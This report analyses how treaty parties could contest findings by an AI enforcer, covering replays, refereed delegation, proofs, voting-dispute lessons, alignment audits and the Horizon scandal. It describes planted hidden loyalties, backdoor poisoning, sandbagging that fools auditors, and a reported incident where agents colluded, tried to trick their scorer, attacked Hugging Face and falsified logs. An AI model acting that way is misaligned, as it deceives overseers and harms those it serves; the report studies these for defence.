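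If the inspectors find nothing, A may be innocent or may have moved the chips before the inspection. Reviewers would then need to know how the enforcer reached its finding.

### Running the enforcer again

A replay depends on records made before the dispute began. When the enforcer enters service, and after every update, its operator should give all the treaty parties a fingerprint of the model, its software and its instructions. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same code. Years later, A could confirm that reviewers were running the same model that had judged it, even if A had never been allowed to see that model.

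A separate system should also fingerprint each input, such as A's electricity records, when it arrives and before the enforcer reads it, and log the result. Each log entry should carry a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If each entry also includes the previous entry's fingerprint, and other parties hold copies of the latest fingerprint, nobody can remove an entry later without being detected.

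After A makes its claim, several parties should rerun the enforcer separately, because the operator alone might hide a discrepancy and A alone might invent one. A's engineers should take part, but they could not be allowed to keep a copy of the model. A could use it to try thousands of disguises for its next hidden data centre until one fooled the enforcer. Scher and Thiergart discuss rerunning sensitive work in a data centre that every side trusts not to leak secrets, but they call this "a tall order".

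Even if everyone is honest, the reruns may not match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once.

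These tiny differences can change a model's words. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which an open model, Qwen-3-235B, answered the same prompt 1,000 times. It gave 80 different answers, even though the settings always selected the most likely next word. *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that an auditor cannot simply compare outputs, because they may differ even when the computation is correct. According to *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a commercial service for checking AI outputs, a single bit of drift would make it harder to tell honest disagreement from dishonesty. A state looking for a pretext could present a harmless difference as proof of a malfunction.

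Better records might remove most of the differences. Cankaya ran several open models on NVIDIA chips and got results that were identical to the last bit whenever these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training
- the division of work among the chips
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests processed together at each step

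Cankaya found true randomness only in a few routines in which the chip adds parallel results in whatever order they arrive. An operator could avoid those routines. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. So reviewers might be able to repeat a finding long after the original chips are gone. But Cankaya has not tested the program on chips from other makers or on a model as large as an enforcer would probably be.

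If the records are incomplete, reviewers could look for a statistical match instead. An AI model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often uses random numbers to choose them. Karvonen and colleagues feed the recorded text into a trusted copy of the model, using the same random numbers, and check whether the copy would have chosen each token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token didn't match, they measured how strongly the copy preferred a different one, because harmless rounding differences usually change only close choices. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the declared model from a compressed version of it almost perfectly.

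This would be good evidence that the operator had run the right model, but it might not settle a close verdict. In a finding of 1,000 tokens, up to about 20 could differ for harmless reasons, and a single changed token, such as "not", could reverse the verdict. If the enforcer reaches opposite verdicts on A when run on two approved types of chip, the evidence was probably too close for it to decide, and a human panel should take the case. The treaty could instead declare that the result from one type of chip always prevails, but then a rounding error would determine whether A was found guilty.

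A replay on the same software would repeat any bug in that software. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. To catch such a fault, reviewers should also run the model on software written by a different team.

### Finding the step where two reruns part

Suppose the operator's rerun shows A in breach, but A's own rerun shows no breach. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how a referee with little computing power can find out who is wrong. Their method, refereed delegation, relies on the fact that two computations that start the same and end differently must diverge at some step.

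If the enforcer's computation has a trillion steps, the referee first asks both sides for a fingerprint of the computer's state after step 500 billion. The disagreement began later if the two fingerprints match and earlier if they differ. The referee then repeats the check at the middle of the remaining half. After 10 rounds about a billion steps remain, after 20 about a million, and after 40 just one. Both sides agree on the state before that step but not on the state after it. The referee carries out the step and rejects the side that got it wrong.

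The referee does not have to trust either side, because the correct result wins as long as one of them is honest. A therefore gains nothing by faking its rerun, and neither does the operator. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, reports that a prototype for Windows programs was practical on real cloud servers. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for blockchains, have since built on the idea.

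Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to AI models in *Verde*. Most of them work for Gensyn, a company with a commercial interest in such checks. Their referee first finds the training or inference step where the two runs diverge, and then the single operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication. The search for the step compares fewer than 100 fingerprints at a time, so each side sends them all at once instead of repeatedly halving the range. If the two sides used different operations, the referee can look up the right one in the model's design. If they used different inputs, earlier fingerprints show which is correct. The referee needs to do a calculation only if the operation and inputs match but the outputs differ. That calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the whole model.

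All this assumes that honest reruns match exactly. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that adds numbers in a fixed order on different chips. It roughly doubled the response time of an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. So far the software ensures matching results only when each side uses a single chip, but an enforcer would probably need many.

A treaty would also need deadlines. Without them, A could stall by holding a diplomatic consultation over each of 40 rounds of questions. A side that failed to answer in time should lose that part of the dispute.

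Refereed delegation cannot help if the two sides disagree about where the computation should have started. *Dave* (2024), which describes a later version, says the players and the referee must agree beforehand on the initial state and the rule for each step. If A says the electricity records were forged, or the model was disloyal before it opened the file, the referee has no later step to find. The method also fails if both sides are dishonest. That seems unlikely between opponents, but it could happen if A had bribed the operator.

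### Proofs that need no rerun

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could show that the declared model produced the finding, without revealing the model or asking anyone to run it again. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the operator first commits to the model's weights through a fingerprint, then expresses the computation as a huge set of equations and answers random challenges about them. If the numbers did not satisfy the equations, the operator would almost certainly fail a challenge. One standard technique can check a sum of about a trillion terms in 40 short rounds.

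Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues collected these figures, which come from different machines and are not directly comparable.

| Computation | Reported speed of proof |
|---|---|
| A model with 13 billion parameters processes 2,048 tokens | About 13 minutes |
| GPT-2, a small model from 2019, writes text | Up to 174 tokens a minute |
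| One fine-tuning step on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, writes text | 53 tokens a second |

The last figure comes from a company's blog post, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. If it is right, proofs are becoming fast enough for routine use. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that one of the older systems would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. Some newer systems are faster because they prove the whole answer at once rather than starting again for every token.

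Even the slower methods might be acceptable for a single contested finding. At the speed in the first row, a file of 100,000 tokens would take about 11 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the size of the model, an enforcer with a trillion parameters would need about five weeks on one chip. This is a rough extrapolation, and such a large model might not fit in the available memory. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model's numbers to a simpler format before proving anything. The enforcer would have to use that format when it judged A, or the proof would concern a slightly different model.

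Refereed delegation seems the better choice while proofs still require so much computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes less than ten times as much computation as the original task, compared with at least 10,000 times as much for a proof. Refereed delegation needs two parties with a reason to check each other, which A and the operator would have. A proof would be more useful if the operator refused to give A's engineers access to the model.

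### Receipts and false complaints

A could also complain about something that happened before the enforcer began its calculation. For example, A might say that it submitted proof of its weather forecasts and the enforcer lost the file.

Voting researchers call a false complaint of this kind a defaming attack. A voter falsely claims that the system changed or dropped a vote. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) points out that such an attack does not alter the count but can make people believe that somebody has altered it.

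Some voting systems give voters a receipt with an encrypted copy of their vote, which they can later look up on a public list. If receipts were easy to forge, a dishonest voter could produce one for a vote they never cast. To guard against this, the electronic system vVote, which took 1,121 votes in the November 2014 state election in Victoria, Australia, printed a digital signature on every receipt.

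A compromised machine could get round this by printing a bad signature whenever it was going to discard a vote, which would make the cheated voter look like a forger. Culnane, Ryan and colleagues (2014) therefore say in *vVote* that the system gives voters evidence of wrongdoing provided they check the signature before leaving the polling station. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues add that independent observers need to see the machine print the bad receipt, since the voter might otherwise have brought it with them.

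An AI treaty could require the enforcer to issue a signed receipt, containing a fingerprint of the file, for every file a state submits. If A held a valid receipt for a file that was missing from the enforcer's log, it would have proved a fault. Without a receipt, A would have a weak case unless the enforcer had refused to issue one. To guard against a refusal, A could send its files through a neutral registry that kept its own copies. A should also check the signature on each receipt the day it arrives.

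David Basin, Saša Radomirović and Lara Schmid analysed these disputes mathematically in *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020). They assumed that both the voter and the election authority might lie, and asked under what conditions a third party could always tell who was right. They also required honest voters to have their evidence by the end of the election. Similarly, A should have proof of what it submitted before the enforcer records a finding, because proof that appeared only afterwards would be hard to distinguish from an excuse.

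Sometimes the victim of a fault cannot prove it. Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark studied machines that let voters choose candidates on a touchscreen and then print the ballot. If a machine prints the wrong name, only the voter knows which name she selected. An official cannot tell whether the machine changed her choice, she made a mistake or she is lying. The researchers call a voting system contestable if it can produce public evidence of a fault that changed the result, and they argue that these machines are not contestable.

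Voters may not notice when a voting machine changes their choices. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) describes experiments in which a machine deliberately did this on its summary screen, and only a third to a half of voters spotted it. Wallach proposes that auditors use the machines as voters would during the election and check the ballots they produce. If a machine alters 1% of ballots, 500 such tests have a better than 99% chance of catching it. The auditors know what they entered, so a wrong ballot would prove a fault without relying on any voter's word.

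If A explained itself to the enforcer in a private interview and the enforcer recorded a confession, A would be in the voter's position. A recording signed by both sides would prevent that dispute. Reviewers could also submit test files and conduct test interviews throughout the year, without letting the enforcer know which were tests. But Wallach describes how malicious voting software could behave properly until someone entered a secret signal, such as an unusual write-in candidate. An enforcer with a similar trigger might pass thousands of tests.

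### What a matching replay leaves open

In November 2006, voting machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice in the US House race for about 15% of voters, far more than would have skipped the race on purpose. The official margin was 369 votes. Some researchers blamed a confusing screen layout, and others suspected that the machines had failed. According to Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, the machines' records were not good enough to establish the cause or what the voters had intended. There were no paper ballots, so a recount could only add up the same electronic records.

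A replay has the same limitation. Suppose A says it claimed the weather-forecasting exemption on the enforcer's online form, but the log contains no such claim. The form may have failed, A's official may have missed a button, or A may be lying. Rerunning the enforcer can't show which of these happened, because the claim will be missing from every replay.

A matching replay shows that the declared model produces the recorded finding from the recorded inputs. Reviewers can then largely rule out a substituted model, an altered verdict or a temporary hardware fault. They still need other evidence to judge whether the inputs were true, whether the treaty supports the enforcer's reading, and whether the enforcer was trying to apply the treaty at all.

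| Other evidence | Replay matches | Replay does not match, even allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the breach | The finding was correct | The finding was correct, but the enforcer or its records need repair |
| Shows that there was no breach | The finding was false, perhaps because of bad inputs, a lasting bug, a misreading or misalignment | The finding was false, perhaps because of a hardware fault, a substituted model or altered records |
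| Is inconclusive | The case depends on the inputs, the reading of the treaty and the enforcer's aims | The finding is poor evidence against A until someone explains the difference |

An innocent state is in the most danger when the evidence is inconclusive but a replay matches the original finding, because the match looks like confirmation. Suppose the enforcer is secretly loyal to state B and treats every ambiguous record as proof against state A. Laboratories in three countries rerun the enforcer and get the same finding, and the operator adds a valid zero-knowledge proof. They have all done their work correctly, but they have only reproduced a misaligned system's decision.

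## Testing the enforcer itself for misalignment

Reviewers would need an alignment audit to find out whether the enforcer that judged State A was secretly loyal to State B. Auditors look for aims or habits that an AI system's developers did not intend or did not disclose. They can examine the system's behaviour, training data and internal workings.

Behaviour is the easiest to examine, because auditors only need to send the enforcer text and read its replies. They can question it directly or give it invented cases. They can also write the first few words of an answer and let it continue, or have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep something out of its replies sometimes reveals it when writing as somebody else.

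Reading the enforcer's stated reasons for its findings would not be enough to test it for misalignment. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents may exploit loopholes in a treaty, with or without a state's orders. An enforcer with the same legal skill could make a biased finding look well argued.

If the enforcer's builder kept a full record of the training data and hands it over, auditors can search it for examples that may have taught the enforcer to favour B. Auditors can also read the enforcer's activations, which are the numbers it calculates as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to these numbers to detect one thing, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into features that people can label, such as "criticism of government". An activation oracle is a second model trained to describe the enforcer's activations in plain language.

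### Blind exercises with planted faults

Nobody knows which ordinary AI models have hidden aims, so nobody can measure how often audits miss them. Researchers therefore plant an aim in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated systems that rate AI answers during training, even where those systems make mistakes. Four teams looked for the aim and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The exercise included no models without a planted aim, so it could not measure false alarms.

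AI agents have since played the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Checking for a known fault is much easier than discovering an unknown one. Another agent, which designed tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

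The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise that included innocent models, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed what they could do by deliberately doing badly on some tests. It gave the three innocent models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. The second team classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but got only two of the five right.

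Five models and one team are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the first team was trying to cause false alarms. But an enforcer could easily have harmless oddities. It might write stiffly because it learned from translated treaties, or cite one state's courts more often because those courts publish more. A government looking for evidence of disloyalty would point to such habits.

Audits do better when the model does not try to hide its misalignment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of the two innocent models. Such an audit would probably catch an enforcer that openly favoured B, but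 a state that planted a loyalty would presumably also train the enforcer to hide it.

Sheshadri and colleagues provide the broadest comparison so far. They planted 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent used ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% when it also used the best extra tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the tested model to complete. Tools that read the model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools.

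The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and taught the model to hide it. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A newer and more capable investigator would probably do better, but all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would accuse an innocent one. There is some reason to worry about false accusations, because models often admitted to faults they did not have when one tool altered their activations to make them more honest. If A's experts extracted a confession of loyalty to B in this way, reviewers should try the same technique on a system known to be innocent before giving the confession any weight.

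Some automated audits look for misconduct in ordinary models instead. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, often out of overeagerness, such as getting carried away with a role or pursuing the assigned goal too hard. If an enforcer occasionally broke a procedural rule in simulations, A could truthfully say that it had misbehaved, but this would be weak evidence that it was serving B.

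### Looking for loyalty to one state

The fault A alleges may appear only in a narrow set of cases. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to favour one politician. The models encouraged users who held extreme views to act on them if doing so would help the politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. They showed this loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met those conditions, and in at most 1% when the researchers substituted a different politician.

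Auditors questioned the models in five standard ways and detected nothing unless they knew the politician's name, even when they knew the circumstances that triggered the loyalty. When they did know the name, they succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and the method. These figures are rough because the auditors tried each method only 30 times on each model. They also could not read the models' internals, and doing so might have helped.

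Reviewers checking a treaty enforcer for a hidden loyalty can more easily guess whom it would benefit than when it would operate. The likely beneficiaries are mostly the treaty parties and the enforcer's builder, but the loyalty might operate only in cases about exported chips, or only after a certain date. Lamerton and Roger suggest comparing every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, but think this would be too expensive even for a moderately long list. With 50 states, 200 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, auditors would need 200,000 conversations. An international organisation could perhaps manage that, since automated auditors can run conversations in parallel, but the effort would be wasted if the list left out the right condition.

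The training data offered a better chance of detection. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each training set were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the set, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When they made up about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was planted. This is encouraging because one planted example is enough to start an investigation.

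A saboteur could use far fewer examples, though. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which around 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If an enforcer were trained on 10 million documents and 250 were planted, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.25% chance of including one. Auditors would have to screen the whole collection, and if their software wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent documents, they would have about 100,000 false leads. Some recent methods of planting a behaviour also use data that looks innocent to any monitor. The parties would therefore be safer if they controlled who can add training data and kept a signed record of every addition.

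### Exchanging the states' names

The identity-swap test applies the name change described earlier to many case files, to check whether the enforcer treats A differently because it is A.

Lamerton and Roger ran a similar test by swapping politicians' names. When auditors knew both the favoured politician and the triggering circumstances, the model showed its loyalty in 18% of attempts, compared with 4–8% when they substituted four other politicians. When auditors knew only the politician, a similar comparison showed no meaningful difference. Swapping names exposes a loyalty only if the test files include the kind of case that triggers it.

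A small bias takes many files to detect. Suppose the enforcer finds a breach in 10% of files that name B and 12% of comparable files that name A. If reviewers use separate groups of files for the two states, they need about 3,800 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one where none exists. They need so many because the strength of the evidence varies from file to file, and one group may contain more strong cases by chance.

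Pairing removes that problem because the enforcer judges each file once with A's name and once with B's. Files that get the same verdict both times give no evidence of bias, so reviewers check only the files whose verdict changes to see whether the changes mostly go against A. This is McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues used to confirm that their sandbagging models did better on the same questions when a secret password was present.

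The test needs roughly 7.85c/d² pairs, where c is the share of files whose verdict changes with the name and d is the net rise in findings against A. In this illustration, d is always two percentage points.

| Verdict worse for A | Verdict better for A | All changed verdicts (c) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 3% | about 590 |
| 6% | 4% | 10% | about 1,960 |
| 10.8% | 8.8% | 19.6% | about 3,800 |

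In the last row, the two verdicts on a file are no more alike than verdicts on unrelated files, so pairing has no advantage. An enforcer whose verdicts often varied at random would be close to this. Reviewers can reduce the randomness by fixing the settings, as they would for a replay, or by running each version several times and taking the majority verdict.

Reviewers can reduce the number of pairs further by choosing close cases, because a bias is unlikely to change the verdict when the evidence is overwhelming. If the name turned 20% of close cases against A and 2% in its favour, about 50 pairs would probably reveal the bias. A real enforcer might produce only a few dozen findings a year, so reviewers would have to invent most of the files, and 50 realistic ones are much easier to write than 3,800.

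The main difficulty is that a file may reveal which state it describes even after reviewers change the state's name. A's file contains coordinates, electricity records in A's format, and the names of towns and chip suppliers. If reviewers just replace "A" with "B", the enforcer may still recognise A from these details, or notice that they don't fit B and infer that it is being tested. If reviewers remove all these details, they may also remove the evidence the finding depends on.

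One solution is to write files about invented places from the start, so that either state could be involved. Reviewers could check the disguise by asking a separate model to guess which state a file describes once the names are gone. With 20 treaty parties, guesses should be right about 5% of the time if the disguise works. If they are right 60% of the time, the files still reveal the state, and the finding that names make no difference would mean little.

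Reviewers should also compare A with several states, including some on the opposing side, because a bias may cover more than one state. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their model without examples of other politicians to ignore, and it learned a broader loyalty that extended to some politicians with similar politics. An enforcer hostile to A's whole alliance might treat A and its ally C equally badly, so swapping their names would show no bias.

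### What an audit result shows

How much an audit changes the probability of a defect depends on how many defects it catches and how many false alarms it gives. In the earlier illustration, 902 states complained and 20 of the complaints were correct, so the chance that any one complaint pointed to a material defect was about 2.2%. Suppose an audit of each contested finding catches 80% of such defects and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. It would flag 16 of the 20 correct complaints and about 44 of the 882 incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the chance of a defect to 16 in 60, or about 27%.

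So even with a fairly good audit, nearly three-quarters of the positive results would be false alarms. A positive result therefore justifies further investigation but is weak grounds for clearing A. A second positive from an equally good audit would raise the chance that the enforcer is misaligned to about 85% if the two audits made unrelated mistakes. If both used the same tools, the second would raise it much less.

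Of the about 842 complaints for which the audit finds no defect, 4 are correct, so the chance of a defect falls to about 0.5%. This is mainly because the chance was already low before the audit. The table shows the results for less accurate audits.

| Defects caught | False alarms | Chance of a defect after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
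| 20% | 5% | 8% | 1.9% |

A clean result from the audit in the last row would reduce the chance only from 2.2% to 1.9%. Based on the blind exercises, audits for a well-hidden loyalty may be more like this one than the one in the first row.

These calculations treat each audit as a separate check on one finding. In practice, one enforcer would issue all the findings, and much of each audit would examine the whole system. A false alarm about the system would help every guilty state at once, and a loyalty that the audit missed would leave every affected state without a remedy. This is a good reason to repeat the system-wide audit with different teams.

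A test that finds no misalignment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Some planted behaviours may also be undetectable in principle.

The treaty parties could test how good their audit is by running their own blind exercise. Before the enforcer entered service, a trusted group would make some copies with planted loyalties and some without, and auditors would try to tell them apart. If they caught 16 of 20 disloyal copies and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean ones, the results would match the first row of the table. But with so few copies, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 24%, and a positive result would then raise the chance of a defect to only about 7%. The group would also have to guard or destroy the disloyal copies, since a state that stole one could study it to learn how to make a better version.

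The copies would also need several kinds of planted loyalty. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that read the models' internals still found the quirk much more easily in some than in others. It was often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training or passed it from one model to another. An audit that does well on copies with a loyalty added late in training might therefore miss one that was present from the start.

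### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, when they were supposed to be doing a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let outsiders investigate why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their conclusions on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

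The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. By their estimate, OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

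Reviewers of an enforcer could learn a lot from how the team got this unusually detailed account of motives. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from an OpenAI search for signs of the intrusion, so it might have left out relevant agents. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. To check whether these were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity. A review body could use the same method to check whether an operator had handed over all of an enforcer's records.

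The agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones. This is another reason to have a separate system keep the enforcer's log.

The investigators had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack. METR reported that the model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could have lied without the investigators noticing. In a treaty dispute, A would object if a copy of the enforcer helped to clear it. Reviewers should use at least one model from a different developer and have people check a random sample of its work.

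The investigators could not test whether the main model involved would do the same again under slightly different conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They did not know why so many agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. None of these was among the seven questions OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI also chose the dates to investigate and could remove non-public information, although METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where METR's report noted otherwise. OpenAI wrote a separate report, partly informed by the investigation, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not try to confirm.

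The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Those powers would matter even more in A's case. The Hugging Face investigators started with obvious misconduct and reconstructed the reasons for it, whereas A's reviewers would start with a finding that might be correct and have to determine whether there was a bad reason behind it. Records of the enforcer's reasoning would be much less useful if they contained only a plausible legal argument. The reviewers would need a working copy of the enforcer so that they could change the facts and names and see how it responded.

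### How a state could exploit the remaining doubt

No audit can prove that an enforcer has no hidden aims. A could exploit this by treating every clean result as proof that the auditors had looked in the wrong place. If they found no loyalty to B in 1,000 cases about chip exports, A could say that the loyalty appeared only in cases about data centres. If they then tested those, A could say that it appeared only on certain dates. Each request for more testing might sound reasonable, and A would benefit from the delay if the sanctions were on hold.

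A could also keep testing until the enforcer failed. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and A demands 20 unrelated tests, a loyal enforcer has about a 64% chance of failing at least one. A's foreign minister could then truthfully announce that the enforcer had failed a test for bias. To guard against this, reviewers could count a failure only if it repeated on a fresh set of files. If the repeat has the same 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that a loyal enforcer fails both rounds of at least one test falls to about 5%.

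Honest auditors would give A more material. If they reported that their methods miss 20% of hidden loyalties, A could say that there was a 20% chance the enforcer was disloyal. The correct figure in the illustration is 0.5%, because most enforcers that pass the audit have no hidden loyalty. METR repeatedly acknowledges in its report what it could not rule out, and a hostile government could quote only those passages. Auditors should still publish their uncertainties, but they should also state how likely the enforcer is to have a defect given the audit's results, and the assumptions behind that estimate, so that journalists don't have to work it out from the error rates.

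The parties could limit these tactics by agreeing on a standard set of tests and pass marks before the enforcer made any findings. A could then add a fixed number of tests of its own. For each, it would have to say in advance which state it thought the enforcer favoured, in what kind of case, and what result would count against the enforcer. A precise accusation would also help the auditors, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors did better once they knew whom the model favoured. But an innocent A might not know why the enforcer got its case wrong, so the standard audit should go ahead even if A can't name a favoured state.

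Even well-designed tests would leave some doubt, and the operator, too, should not be able to exploit it by presenting a clean audit as proof that the finding was correct. The doubt matters less where inspectors have confirmed the breach themselves, whatever level of proof the treaty demands.

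## Who must prove what, how strongly, and what happens meanwhile

The treaty has to settle who loses if inspections and audits leave a malfunction claim undecided. The side with the burden of proof loses if it fails to persuade the reviewers, and the standard of proof sets how strong its case must be. State A carries the burden if the treaty presumes that the enforcer works; otherwise the operator does.

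English courts and sports tribunals both presume that certain technical systems work. They differ in what the accused has to show to overturn the presumption, and in how easily the accused can get the evidence.

### The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Faults in Horizon made it look as if cash had disappeared. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the apparent shortfalls and often prosecuted them, which it could do without involving the police or state prosecutors. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives.

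The law of evidence made these cases easier to bring. Until 2000, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data entered incorrectly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that after the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. If the accused can show that the software may have been faulty, the burden shifts to whoever relies on the evidence.

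That burden was hard to meet because the subpostmasters could see little beyond their own terminals, while Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. Days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers had received a note about a Horizon bug that made branch figures disagree, but her defence never saw it.

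Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting, often after the Post Office offered to drop a theft charge. If admitting a breach reduces the penalty too much, an innocent state could face the same pressure to confess.

In 2007 Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, lost a civil case over about £26,000. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He had no lawyer, and the judge ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs.

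Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, but the Post Office kept defending Horizon. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that the system was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Eventually 555 subpostmasters sued together, and their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing.

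That December, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court's *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019) that the original version of Horizon, used until 2010, was not remotely robust and that its replacement also had many bugs. Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied. An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs and the years they affected branches.

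A court quashed the first six convictions in December 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew. The court dismissed three other appeals because Horizon's data had not been essential to those prosecutions. So the court checked whether the fault mattered in each case, even though Horizon was already known to be defective.

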